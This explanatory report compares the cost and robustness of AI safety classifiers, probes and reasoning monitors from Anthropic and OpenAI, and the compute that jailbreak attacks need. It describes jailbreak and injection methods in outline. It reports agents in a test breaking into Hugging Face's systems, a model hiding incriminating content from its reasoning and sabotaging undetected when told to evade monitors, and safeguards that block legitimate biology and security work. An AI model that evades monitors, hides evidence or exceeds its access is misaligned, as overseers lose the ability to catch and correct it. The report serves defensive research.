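The researchers compared detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, excluding those by people whose work had gone into training. They set each detector to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The probe, trained on Claude Sonnet 4, missed fewer attacks than the small screening model and almost matched the classifier built on Haiku 4.5.

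It flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did. Setting every detector to flag general conversations at the same rate hides this difference, because few of those conversations are about chemistry.

A separate classifier receives only the text, so it must decode a disguised request itself, and one built on a smaller model may fail to. A probe uses the activations of the model that is carrying out the request. If Claude has decoded a scattered question well enough to answer it, those activations should contain some trace of the real subject, whatever the text looks like. But a probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, while a classifier can relate distant parts of a conversation to each other.

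This explanation is conjecture, but the measurements fit it. When the researchers ranked the attacks by each detector's harmfulness score, the rankings from the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than those from the two separate classifiers. All the detectors were trained on similar data, so differences in training data are unlikely to explain the lower agreement.

Combining detectors is useful when they make different mistakes. If two detectors each miss 5% of attacks, both miss the same attack only 0.25% of the time when their mistakes are unrelated, but 5% of the time when they always fail on the same attacks. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier gave by far the best result in the test. Averaging the two separate classifiers helped only modestly and used much more compute. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data itself, which slightly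 inflates the results for all the combinations, but equal weights did nearly as well.

Anthropic's post about the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, adds that a model's internal state is much harder to manipulate than its output. This is plausible if an attacker can only send text, but the text determines the internal state, so an attacker who can keep trying may still find a wording that the probe scores as harmless. The 7,000 stored attacks can't test this because nobody wrote them to fool a probe.

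### The production system

In the final design, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange while the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built on Haiku 4.5. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% for the probe and 45% for the classifier.

The combination can only help with exchanges that the probe passes on to the classifier. If the probe rates an attack as harmless, the classifier never runs on it, even if it would have given the attack a high score. Using two different detectors therefore brings its full benefit in deciding which of the passed-on exchanges to block, but less in finding attacks.

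Anthropic ran the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, scoring requests without acting on them. The probe flagged about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges. More than 99% of the flagged exchanges would therefore have gone through.

The probe uses almost no compute, so $c_1$ is negligible and the total compute is about $0.055\,c_2$. This is about an eighth of the $0.43\,c_2$ that the earlier cascade used, as Cunningham and colleagues also report.

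The saving now depends almost entirely on $f$, the share of exchanges that the probe passes on for further checking. If a business's staff ask about toxicology all day, the probe might pass on half of their exchanges, and checking that business's exchanges would then cost about nine times the average. An earlier cascade with a screening model was less sensitive to $f$, because most of its cost was the same for every customer.

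### Four systems and 21 flaws

The table compares the four systems. The second column shows each system's cost relative to the old design, which is set at 100. The third column converts this to a share of the main model's cost, assuming that the old design still adds 23.7%.

| System and guarded model | Relative cost | Share of main model's cost | High-risk flaws and queries | Flaws per thousand queries | Refusals in production |
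|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 23.7% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier, Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 35.6% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade, Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 6.6% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.8% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the last system uses the least compute and is the most robust. The difference in compute is far too large to be due to chance, but the evidence on robustness is limited because the four rates are based on a total of 21 flaws.

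If the final system were as easy to break as the old one, attackers would still have found one flaw or none in 198,000 queries about 15% of the time. The 95% interval for the final system's rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 flaws per thousand queries, which includes the rates of all the other systems. The evidence that the exchange classifier improved on the old design is weaker still, because a result at least that favourable would occur about a quarter of the time if nothing had changed.

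Together, the three newer systems had eight flaws in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. A result that good would occur by chance between 4% and 5% of the time. All three judge the answer with the question in view, so this is moderate evidence that doing so helps, but it doesn't show which of the three is best. The real uncertainty is greater than these calculations imply, because they treat queries as independent and one skilled person may find several flaws.

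The conditions also changed between tests. The systems guarded different models, though earlier work suggests that the classifiers matter more than the model behind them. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for detailed answers and less for methods that worked on only a few questions, and replaced four of the eight questions. It also gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. The new rewards may have reduced the count of flaws by discouraging people from submitting partial successes, but the extra information probably increased it by making attackers more effective. It is not known which effect was larger.

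A rate per query is also a flawed measure of safety, because an attacker who sends a million automated queries and breaks the system once produces a very low rate but still has a working jailbreak. Hours of work would better measure how hard an attack is. About 1,700 hours of attempts on the final system turned up one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to find.

#### Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak

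Anthropic's post states that no one had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for the final system. Whether that is true depends on the definition of a universal jailbreak, which Cunningham and colleagues define as one that works consistently on a majority of the questions in a domain. Their one high-risk flaw passed on a majority, at least six of eight questions.

The claim of "no universal jailbreak" holds under the paper's stricter standard, which requires a method to pass on all eight questions. That standard is reasonable if a weapon needs every step, since an attacker stuck on two of the questions may get no further. But the attacker could also look for those two answers elsewhere, and at least one method still got answers on most of the subject.

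#### Two refusal rates for the old design

In 2025, Anthropic reported that its classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The table lists 0.073% for the system labeled last generation. Both figures are for systems with separate input and output classifiers, but the systems differ. The 2025 figure comes from testing a system that covered only chemical weapons on 5,000 stored conversations. The later figure comes from the first week of real traffic for a new version that covered a broader subject and used its own threshold.

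Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals by comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the old 0.38 points. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. The final system refused more than the two designs just before it, which refused 0.038% and 0.036% of exchanges. Most of the improvement in refusals therefore came before the probe, and the probe may have reversed some of it. Even so, 0.05% is one exchange in 2,000, few enough that most customers would never see a refusal.

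### How the overhead fell below 1%

The final system costs 3.5% as much as the old design. If the old design still added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model, the final system would add about 0.8%. That is about $8 for every $1,000 spent running the model, instead of $237.

The details make this assumption doubtful. The 23.7% figure was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two Haiku classifiers and 2025 traffic. The version that Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for comparison guarded a different model and had a smaller output classifier, and they report its compute use only relative to the other systems.

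Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4's traffic. This is close to 0.8% but doesn't confirm it, because the final system guards Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4 was larger and more expensive, so the same classifiers would add a higher percentage to the cost of Sonnet. The post doesn't include the prices and traffic needed to calculate how much higher. The overhead on Sonnet 4.5 may well be a few per cent, which would still be far below 23.7%.

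Part of the fall also came from a newer model and better software, which cut the cost of the second stage by a factor of three independently of the new design. Without that reduction, the final system would cost about 10.5% as much as the old one, or 2.5% of the main model's cost on the same assumption. The same improvements would presumably have made the old design cheaper too, so a comparison on equal terms would show a smaller saving than the table does, though still a large one.

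### Attacks and retraining since January

In February 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method for developing universal jailbreaks. It believes this is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals and learns only whether each input was blocked. A low rate of flaws per query gives little protection against such an attack, because a program can keep sending queries long after a person would have given up.

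However, the provider can also learn from blocks. An attacker who learns from being blocked has to be blocked repeatedly, and a company that watches for this can close the account. Bounty programmes don't use such measures, because participants have permission to try. The classifiers may therefore be easier to break than the bounty results suggest, but an attack on the deployed service may be harder to complete unnoticed.

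Anthropic has since extended the classifiers to more subjects. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. In a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic calls them an extension of its earlier work. Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 instead, as they later did with Fable 5.1. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions and that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

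The 5% and the 0.05% in the January paper are not directly comparable, because the first is an upper limit and counts sessions, while the second counts single requests. But they show how much the figure depends on what a company decides to block. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the older model.

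Later in June, the US government suspended foreign access to Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that no one had found a universal jailbreak, but predicted that someone eventually would.

The case concerned software, not weapons. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had seen the government's report, explained in a post quoted by Willison that Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues but complied when asked to fix it. Fixing a flaw requires finding it. A classifier that judges the whole exchange can detect a disguised harmful request, but this request wasn't disguised, and the answer is equally useful to an attacker and a defender.

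Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so as not to delay the model for everyone else. Anthropic then added more detailed exceptions for harmless uses to the constitution and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its own tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%.

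Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model is not yet usable for professional biology research. It plans to give vetted researchers separate access, which requires checking the user as well as the request.

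## OpenAI's safety monitors that reason before they judge

Anthropic had to produce new examples and retrain its classifier before Fable 5 could answer more biology questions. A conventional safeguard classifier infers a rule from thousands of labelled examples rather than reading it, so every policy change requires more training. OpenAI built a monitor that reads the written policy along with the content and reasons about whether the content breaks it, so changing a rule means editing the policy text.

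OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes this internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and announces two open-weight models that work the same way, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

### A policy in the prompt

OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner through reinforcement learning on labelling tasks, rewarding it when its judgment matched that of human experts. A developer using the open models puts a policy in the system message, which holds the operator's instructions, and puts the content to check in the user's message. A gaming forum, for example, could write a policy on posts that discuss cheating. The model reasons at low, medium or high effort and then labels the content.

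OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, though the model can handle about 10,000. Putting several policies in one prompt somewhat reduces accuracy.

Thinking may work better in a monitor than in a chatbot, partly because the monitor is given the rule, as o1 was in the arithmetic tests. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, working out the user's task took up nearly all the extra thinking. A monitor has no such task, so it can spend its thinking on the rules. But OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the open models gives only one accuracy figure per model on each test, so it doesn't show how much accuracy improves with more thinking.

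Developers can read the reasoning to see why the model chose a label. OpenAI warns that this reasoning may contain invented material, including statements that don't match the policy.

### A cheap filter in front of the monitor

Running Safety Reasoner on every message would be slow and expensive, so in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to find content on the subject, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that content. This is a cascade like Anthropic's, except that the first stage detects the topic rather than signs of harm.

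OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code, describes such a monitor for biological weapons. It checks all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, calls to external tools and the final answer. If a first classifier flags something as related to biology, a reasoning model sorts it into the categories of a written taxonomy. One category covers help with weapons. Another covers practical help with designing or spreading a self-replicating biological agent, help that vaccine researchers may also need. A third covers general scientific explanations, which the system can show to the user.

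OpenAI tested both stages for recall, the share of relevant content that a detector catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The topic classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. About a quarter of what it passed on had nothing to do with biology, and checking that content uses extra computation but needn't affect users. The reasoning monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%, so more than a third of its flags were wrong. Those errors affect users, and OpenAI accepts that the system will sometimes block safe uses.

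OpenAI deliberately tested the monitor on hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology. The monitor should do better on ordinary traffic, but attackers send difficult cases like these. As in Anthropic's cascade, anything the first stage misses never reaches the second. The topic classifier scored 96% on a sample resembling normal traffic, but it may miss more biology questions when they are disguised as something else.

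The agent's own training also prevents some unsafe responses. On difficult prompts from testers with doctorates in relevant fields, 12.1% of its responses were unsafe without the monitor. If the monitor caught 83.8% of those, about 2% of all responses would be unsafe and go undetected. That estimate combines results from two different sets of prompts and is probably too low, because a disguised request that gets past the agent's training may also get past the monitor.

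OpenAI also uses Safety Reasoner in GPT-5, its image generator and its video generator, Sora 2. For images and video, it evaluates the output in steps and blocks unsafe material in real time. In some other cases it runs asynchronously, so users get their answers without waiting for the verdict and OpenAI can intervene afterwards. OpenAI can't take back information that someone has already read, but a late verdict is more useful against an attempt to build a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic both expect such an attempt to take weeks or months, so OpenAI can close the account before the project is finished.

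### What 16% of total compute means

OpenAI reports that in some recent launches, the fraction of total compute devoted to safety reasoning was "as high as 16%". This is a share of a total that includes the safety reasoning itself. To express it as an overhead on everything else, divide it by the remaining 84%:

$$\frac{0.16}{1-0.16}\approx 0.19.$$

OpenAI would thus have spent about $19 on safety reasoning for every $100 of other computation. This 19% is comparable with Anthropic's 23.7%, which is already expressed as an overhead on the main model.

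The comparison is still loose, because OpenAI doesn't say which launches it means or what the total includes. If the total covers only the computation used to serve a product, the overhead on serving is 19%. If it also covers other work, such as training, the overhead is higher. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the small classifiers count as safety reasoning.

The 16% figure is also a maximum. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and relatively large amounts of computation, then adjusts the policies as it learns the real risks. The figure may therefore describe the first weeks of a launch rather than normal operation.

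An average can also hide how much computation each review uses. Suppose the topic classifiers send 10% of exchanges (an invented figure) to the reasoning monitor and use almost no computation themselves. If the average overhead is 19%, each review must use 1.9 times as much computation as the exchange it checks. Such a monitor is practical only if most exchanges never reach it.

### Accuracy against larger models

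OpenAI compared the monitors with GPT-5 in its thinking mode and with the general gpt-oss models it made the open monitors from. In the internal test, each model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it got every policy right. The other two columns report F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, on two public moderation datasets.

| Model | Every policy right | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
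|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The internal scores are less alarming than they look. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time if its errors were unrelated. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

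Training the open models as monitors improved their scores more than increasing their size did. Training raised the larger model's score by about 14 points and the smaller one's by 11.5, while the larger monitor, with about six times as many parameters, beat the smaller one by less than three. OpenAI calls it especially surprising that such small models outperformed GPT-5. However, the smaller monitor's lead over GPT-5 is only 0.4 points, and GPT-5 did better than both monitors on ToxicChat. The internal test may also favour models that OpenAI trained to agree with its own experts.

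OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a model that reasons from the policy, and that the reasoning takes a lot of time and computation. A provider with a stable rule and plenty of examples may therefore get better results for less money from a conventional classifier. OpenAI recommends the reasoning monitor for new or changing harms, for subjects too subtle for small classifiers, and for developers who lack examples.

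None of these tests measures robustness, because nobody was attacking the monitor. An attacker could add a line to the content claiming that the content complies with the policy. In a related test in the report, a user's message tries to make the model say "access granted" against the instructions in its system message. The larger monitor resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, compared with 78.0% and 63.9% for the gpt-oss models they came from. OpenAI ran this test with the models acting as chatbots, a use it advises against. But a monitor in normal use also receives the policy in the system message and untrusted text in the user message, so the lower scores are a reason to test it under attack.

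### Keeping the reasoning without the text

Writing out the reasoning token by token is slow. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, tried to keep the reasoning without writing it out. They started with ARBITER, a guard that writes out the strongest harmless reading of a prompt, then the strongest harmful one, and compares them. If a student asks how not to bomb a test at school, the harmless reading is that the student is afraid of failing.

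Their guard, LR-Guard, replaces this text with 32 special tokens at the end of the prompt. Eight stand for the harmless reading, eight for the harmful one and 16 for the comparison. The tokens contain no words. Because they are the same for every prompt, the model can process them in a single pass instead of writing them one by one. At each token, it computes a vector that depends on the prompt. It then writes its verdict.

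The training pushes these vectors to resemble the ones that ARBITER computes while writing the corresponding passage. If $h_i$ summarises ARBITER's vectors for passage $i$, and $z_i$ summarises LR-Guard's, this part of the training minimises

$$\sum_{i\in\{s,u,d\}}\big[1-\cos(h_i,z_i)\big],$$

where $s$, $u$ and $d$ stand for the safe reading, the unsafe reading and the deliberation between them. Each term is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. Further terms train the model to give the right verdict and to reconstruct ARBITER's text on request.

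The table shows the time per prompt on one H100 graphics processor, in milliseconds.

| Output | ARBITER, one prompt at a time | LR-Guard, one at a time | ARBITER, batches of 50 | LR-Guard, batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 9,360 | 70 | 558 | 25 |
| Verdict and the unsafe phrases | 9,821 | 505 | 664 | 61 |
| The same, with reasoning reconstructed | n/a | 2,800 | n/a | 145 |

LR-Guard produces its full output 19.4 times as fast on single prompts and 10.9 times as fast in batches. A busy provider processes many prompts together, so the batch figure better reflects its costs. Other guards that reason in vectors are between 8.9 and 12.9 times as fast as versions of themselves that write out their reasoning, though the hardware and settings differ.

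LR-Guard's greater speed came with little loss of accuracy. On test prompts from the same collections as the training data, its F1 was 88.0% against ARBITER's 87.2% on one collection, 88.9% against 89.1% on another, and 83.7% against 82.3% on ToxicChat. LR-Guard missed 3.3% of a set of ready-made jailbreaks and ARBITER missed 3.9%, but nobody tested either guard against attacks adapted to it. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, LR-Guard raised slightly fewer false alarms (4.0% against 4.8%) but missed more of the unsafe prompts (4.5% against 3.0%).

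It is less clear that LR-Guard still reasons. When Islam and colleagues replaced its vectors for one prompt with those from another prompt with the opposite label, its confidence in the right answer generally fell. So the vectors influence the verdict, but they could be carrying a simple signal of danger, without the model weighing two readings. The reconstructed text doesn't settle this, because the part of the model that writes it also has access to the prompt and could write a plausible argument from the prompt alone. When one annotator checked 100 examples, the reconstructed deliberation agreed with the model's verdict in only 85.

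It is also unclear how much the reasoning contributes, whether or not it is written out. WildGuard, which doesn't reason, scored 88.9% on the test set from its own training collection. LR-Guard scored the same when trained on that collection. On AEGIS2.0, which neither had trained on, WildGuard scored 81.9% and LR-Guard 82.3%. These results fit OpenAI's warning that a classifier trained on enough examples can do without reasoning.

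LR-Guard may also lack Safety Reasoner's main advantage, the ability to follow a new policy without retraining. It received the same short definition of "unsafe" throughout training and testing, so the experiments don't show whether it can do this.

### Monitoring what the agents do

In 2026 OpenAI used the same layered approach to monitor its own agents for unauthorised actions. It expanded this monitoring after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), small classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token, as Anthropic's probes do. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computation to examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to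 alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem.

OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though it varies substantially between workloads. This figure is not comparable to the 19% calculated above, which concerns safety reasoning in product launches, because it covers agents with tools, mostly in training and evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers and did not disclose how much of its total computation it monitors.

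In September, OpenAI extended a similar system to customers' use of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, whenever the model uses tools. The overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the compute required "significant" but gives no percentage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards may also slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task sent through the API stops.

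The monitor depends partly on the agent's written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected, although it broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall. If an agent leaves the evidence out of its reasoning, a monitor won't find it by spending longer reading that reasoning, and would have to rely on the agent's actions and internal activity instead.

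## What defence costs the provider and what attack costs the attacker

Companies report how much computation classifiers and monitors use as a percentage of the main model's, while studies of longer thinking usually count tokens. The two can be compared by calculating the price of a single request with each defence.

### The price of one request

Suppose a customer sends 2,000 tokens to Claude Opus 5.5 and gets a 500-token answer. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* lists the price as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so the input costs 0.8 cents and the answer 1 cent. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, says the company bills thinking as output even when the customer never sees it. The request therefore costs 2.0 cents with 100 tokens of thinking and 33.8 cents with 16,000, about 17 times as much.

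These two lengths are the extremes tested on open-weight models in 2025. Customers can't select either length on Opus 5.5, which adjusts its thinking to the request. They can only change the effort setting and cap the total output.

The table shows what three defences would add to the 2-cent request.

| Addition | Added price | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking for 16,000 tokens instead of 100 | 31.8 cents | 1,590% |
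| Classifiers with a 23.7% overhead | 0.47 cents | 23.7% |
| Classifiers with a 1% overhead | 0.02 cents | 1% |

A provider could use the compute that Anthropic's 2025 classifiers require to generate 237 more tokens of thinking instead. The 2026 version requires enough compute for ten.

The classifier percentages are only approximate here because they come from other models and, for the 23.7%, from conversations with proportionally much longer inputs. If the guard again cost 27% as much per input token as the main model, checking this request would add about 14% to the cost with short thinking. With 16,000 tokens of thinking, it would add about 6%, even if the guard checked all of the thinking.

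List prices also differ from what a request costs the provider. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, the 34-cent request would cost Anthropic about 5 cents, but the rate is an average across all products and may not apply to this request.

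The factor of 17 is uncertain for the same reason. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, but a model does roughly the same number of arithmetic operations for each. By token count, the long request takes about seven times as much computation as the short one. The provider's cost ratio may lie between 7 and 17, because generating tokens one at a time uses the hardware less efficiently than processing a prompt all at once.

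The price ratio can be even higher for agents, which constantly reuse cached text. Anthropic charges 5% of the normal input price for text that Opus 5.5 reads from its cache. If all 2,000 input tokens came from the cache, the long request would cost 27 times as much as the short one.

Who pays also differs between the two kinds of defence. Customers pay for thinking, so a provider that sells more of it earns more. A provider that adds a classifier has to raise its prices or absorb the cost, as OpenAI plans to do with its agent monitoring. Either way, the computation may displace other work. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic's filing as saying that "customer demand exceeds available compute". If so, each token the company uses for defence is one it can't sell to another customer.

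### When thinking has already been paid for

The table counts all the extra thinking as a security cost, which is often wrong. A provider usually pays for extra thinking because it makes answers more accurate, and any robustness comes with it. Economists call this a joint cost. A farmer who keeps sheep for wool and meat can't say how much of the feed went into the wool, so any split of the feed bill between the two is arbitrary.

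The farmer can still work out what it would cost to produce more wool. In the same way, a provider can compare the thinking it would buy for accuracy alone with the thinking it needs for security. If accuracy takes $n_a$ tokens, the desired robustness takes $n_s$, and each token costs $q$, then the cost of robustness is

$$d=q\,\max(0,\;n_s-n_a).$$

Suppose resisting a certain attack takes 4,000 tokens of thinking (an invented figure). A programmer who wants help with a difficult bug may need 4,000 tokens anyway, so the robustness is free. A visitor who asks a museum's chatbot when the café closes needs perhaps 100. The other 3,900 tokens add 7.8 cents, spent only on robustness.

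An easy task can still expose the model to an attack. An assistant needs little thinking to summarise a short email, but the email may contain planted instructions. Anthropic notes that models with adaptive thinking may not think at all on a simple request. The protection a provider gets free from thinking the model would do anyway is therefore likely to be smallest on easy tasks, and a provider that wants more has to pay for extra thinking.

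Free protection can also disappear when the provider changes something else. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 uses fewer tokens per task than Opus 5. If a model's robustness depended on how long it thinks, a similar efficiency gain could make the model less robust even though nobody decided to spend less on security.

The formula assumes that thinking improves robustness. For Opus 4.8 in the browser, turning thinking on made attacks more successful, so spending on thinking there should not be counted as a cost of defence.

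Almost all of a classifier's cost can be attributed to defence, because nobody runs classifiers to improve answers, so their overhead is much easier to state. Probes are a partial exception, since they reuse computation from the main model.

### What more computation buys an attacker

These prices don't show how much compute a defence forces an attacker to use. In a study first released in 2024 and later revised, Howe and colleagues measured the compute needed to attack ten Pythia models, the largest with about 12 billion parameters, and several Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. These models are now dated.

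In most of the tests, the researchers used the models as classifiers, so every question has a right answer, as in OpenAI's arithmetic tests. In one test, the prompt contains a system's password and the password a user has typed, and the model has to decide whether they match. The attacker adds a short string of tokens to the end of the prompt and succeeds if the model changes its answer from right to wrong.

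The attackers searched for the string in three ways. The first was to try random tokens. The second was to build the string one token at a time, keeping the most promising candidates at each step. The third was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a white-box method that calculates which substitutions look promising, tests a batch of them on the model and keeps the best.

The attack success rate rose smoothly with the attacker's computation, for every method and with or without adversarial training. Howe and colleagues describe the relationship with a straight line:

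$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b,$$

where $\rho$ is the attack success rate, $\kappa$ is the computation, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the attack. While $\rho$ is small, it is roughly proportional to $\kappa^a$. If $a$ is 1, ten times the computation makes success ten times as likely; if $a$ is 0.5, it makes success about three times as likely. There was no sign of a budget below which attacks were hopeless and above which they suddenly worked. The defences in this study raised the price of success but did not rule it out.

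To see what happens when both sides spend more, the researchers compared the computation $D$ used for adversarial training with the computation $A$ an attacker needed for a 2% success rate. On a logarithmic chart the results followed lines with a slope $s$, which means that

$$A\propto D^{\,s}.$$

In the spam task, $s$ was below 1 for every size of Pythia model, so the attacker gained when both sides doubled their computation. If $s$ were 0.5 (an invented value), a defender that quadrupled its computation would force the attacker only to double its own.

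As models grew, the balance between attack and defence computation shifted in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more computation than defending it. They are extrapolating from models that are tiny by current standards, and nobody knows whether the trend holds for much larger ones.

Even when the slope is below 1, the defender can still use less computation in total than the attacker, because adversarial training happens once while the attacker needs more computation for every input. In the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of a model's pretraining computation on each input succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. That training took as much computation as attacking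 ten inputs, so it would have been worthwhile for a defender who expected thousands of such attacks.

Inference-time defences lack this advantage because the provider has to run them again for every request, so the slopes for adversarial training don't apply to thinking. OpenAI's tests on o1 varied the effort of both attacker and defender, but their measures of the attacker's effort are hard to convert into computation.

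Attackers can also avoid the extra computation a defence demands by changing their method. Howe and colleagues trained models to resist attack strings at the end of a prompt, then put the strings at the beginning. No model of any size reliably resisted the new attack. The new attack took more computation to run, but the defender's training had done little to make it harder.

### Computation to a 50% success rate

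Most evaluations count attempts, as if every attempt took the same amount of compute. A single step of GCG may test 128 candidate strings on the model, while an attack that wraps a request in a ready-made role-play needs only one response from the model. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) propose counting arithmetic operations instead. They borrow the idea from computer security, where the work factor of a system is the computational effort needed to break it.

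Their main measure is the computation an attack needs to reach a 50% success rate. Let $R(\lambda)$ be the share of harmful requests that an attack gets through within $\lambda$ attempts. Let $\bar C(\lambda)$ be the average computation per request up to that point, where the count for each request stops as soon as the attack succeeds. The measure is

$$C_{50}=\min_\lambda\big\{\bar C(\lambda): R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\big\}.$$

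If the attack never succeeds on half the requests within the permitted attempts, the value is infinite. The measure describes the easier half of the requests, so an attacker who needs an answer to a particular hard request may have to spend much more.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three attacks on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten attempts at each request. GCG uses the most compute. Of the other two, one uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, and the other applies a disguise chosen at random from eight, such as role-play or Base64. The table gives $C_{50}$ in TFLOPs, or trillions of operations, for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models in the study.

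| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Increase | Success within ten attempts, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG search | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20-fold | 73% |
| Rewriting by another model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold | 97% |
| Ready-made disguises | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold | 94% |

On another benchmark, the cost of GCG rose 19.8-fold and the cost of the disguises rose 2.7-fold. The two benchmarks share some requests, so this isn't a fully independent check. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model is much better protected than a smaller one against high-cost searches but almost as vulnerable to low-cost tricks.

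The size of this contrast depends partly on what counts as the attacker's computation. After every attempt, an eight-billion-parameter judge checks whether the attack worked, and the researchers include its computation in the attacker's total. For the disguises, the judge seems to account for nearly all of the 8.2 TFLOPs, because the same attack took only 9.2 TFLOPs on an untuned Tulu 3 model, which is 16 times as large as the small Qwen model and should need proportionally more computation per token.

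If the disguises worked on about the first attempt against both of those models, they took about two and a half attempts on average against the seven-billion-parameter model. Without the judge, the compute needed for the disguises would then have risen more than 30-fold, because the target was 15 times as large and needed more queries. The 2.8-fold increase is therefore a poor guide to how an attacker's compute grows with the size of the model. The published length of the judge's input, about 2,000 tokens, also can't be right, since processing that many would take about 32 TFLOPs per attempt. It may be a count of characters.

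The disguises and the rewriting attack still take far less computing time than GCG in absolute terms. On one graphics processor, running either of them on all 200 requests took between half an hour and an hour, or 9 to 18 seconds per request, while GCG took one to three minutes per request. All of these times are too short to deter anyone with a reason to attack.

Attackers can choose their method, so they need only as much compute as the least demanding one that works. For example, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. The training raised the compute needed for the rewriting attack by 43%, from 31.3 to 44.8 TFLOPs. But the disguises already needed less compute, and their requirement rose by only 16%, from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs. The training also made GCG more effective. Before the training, GCG never reached a 50% success rate within ten attempts; afterwards,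 it did so at 189 TFLOPs.

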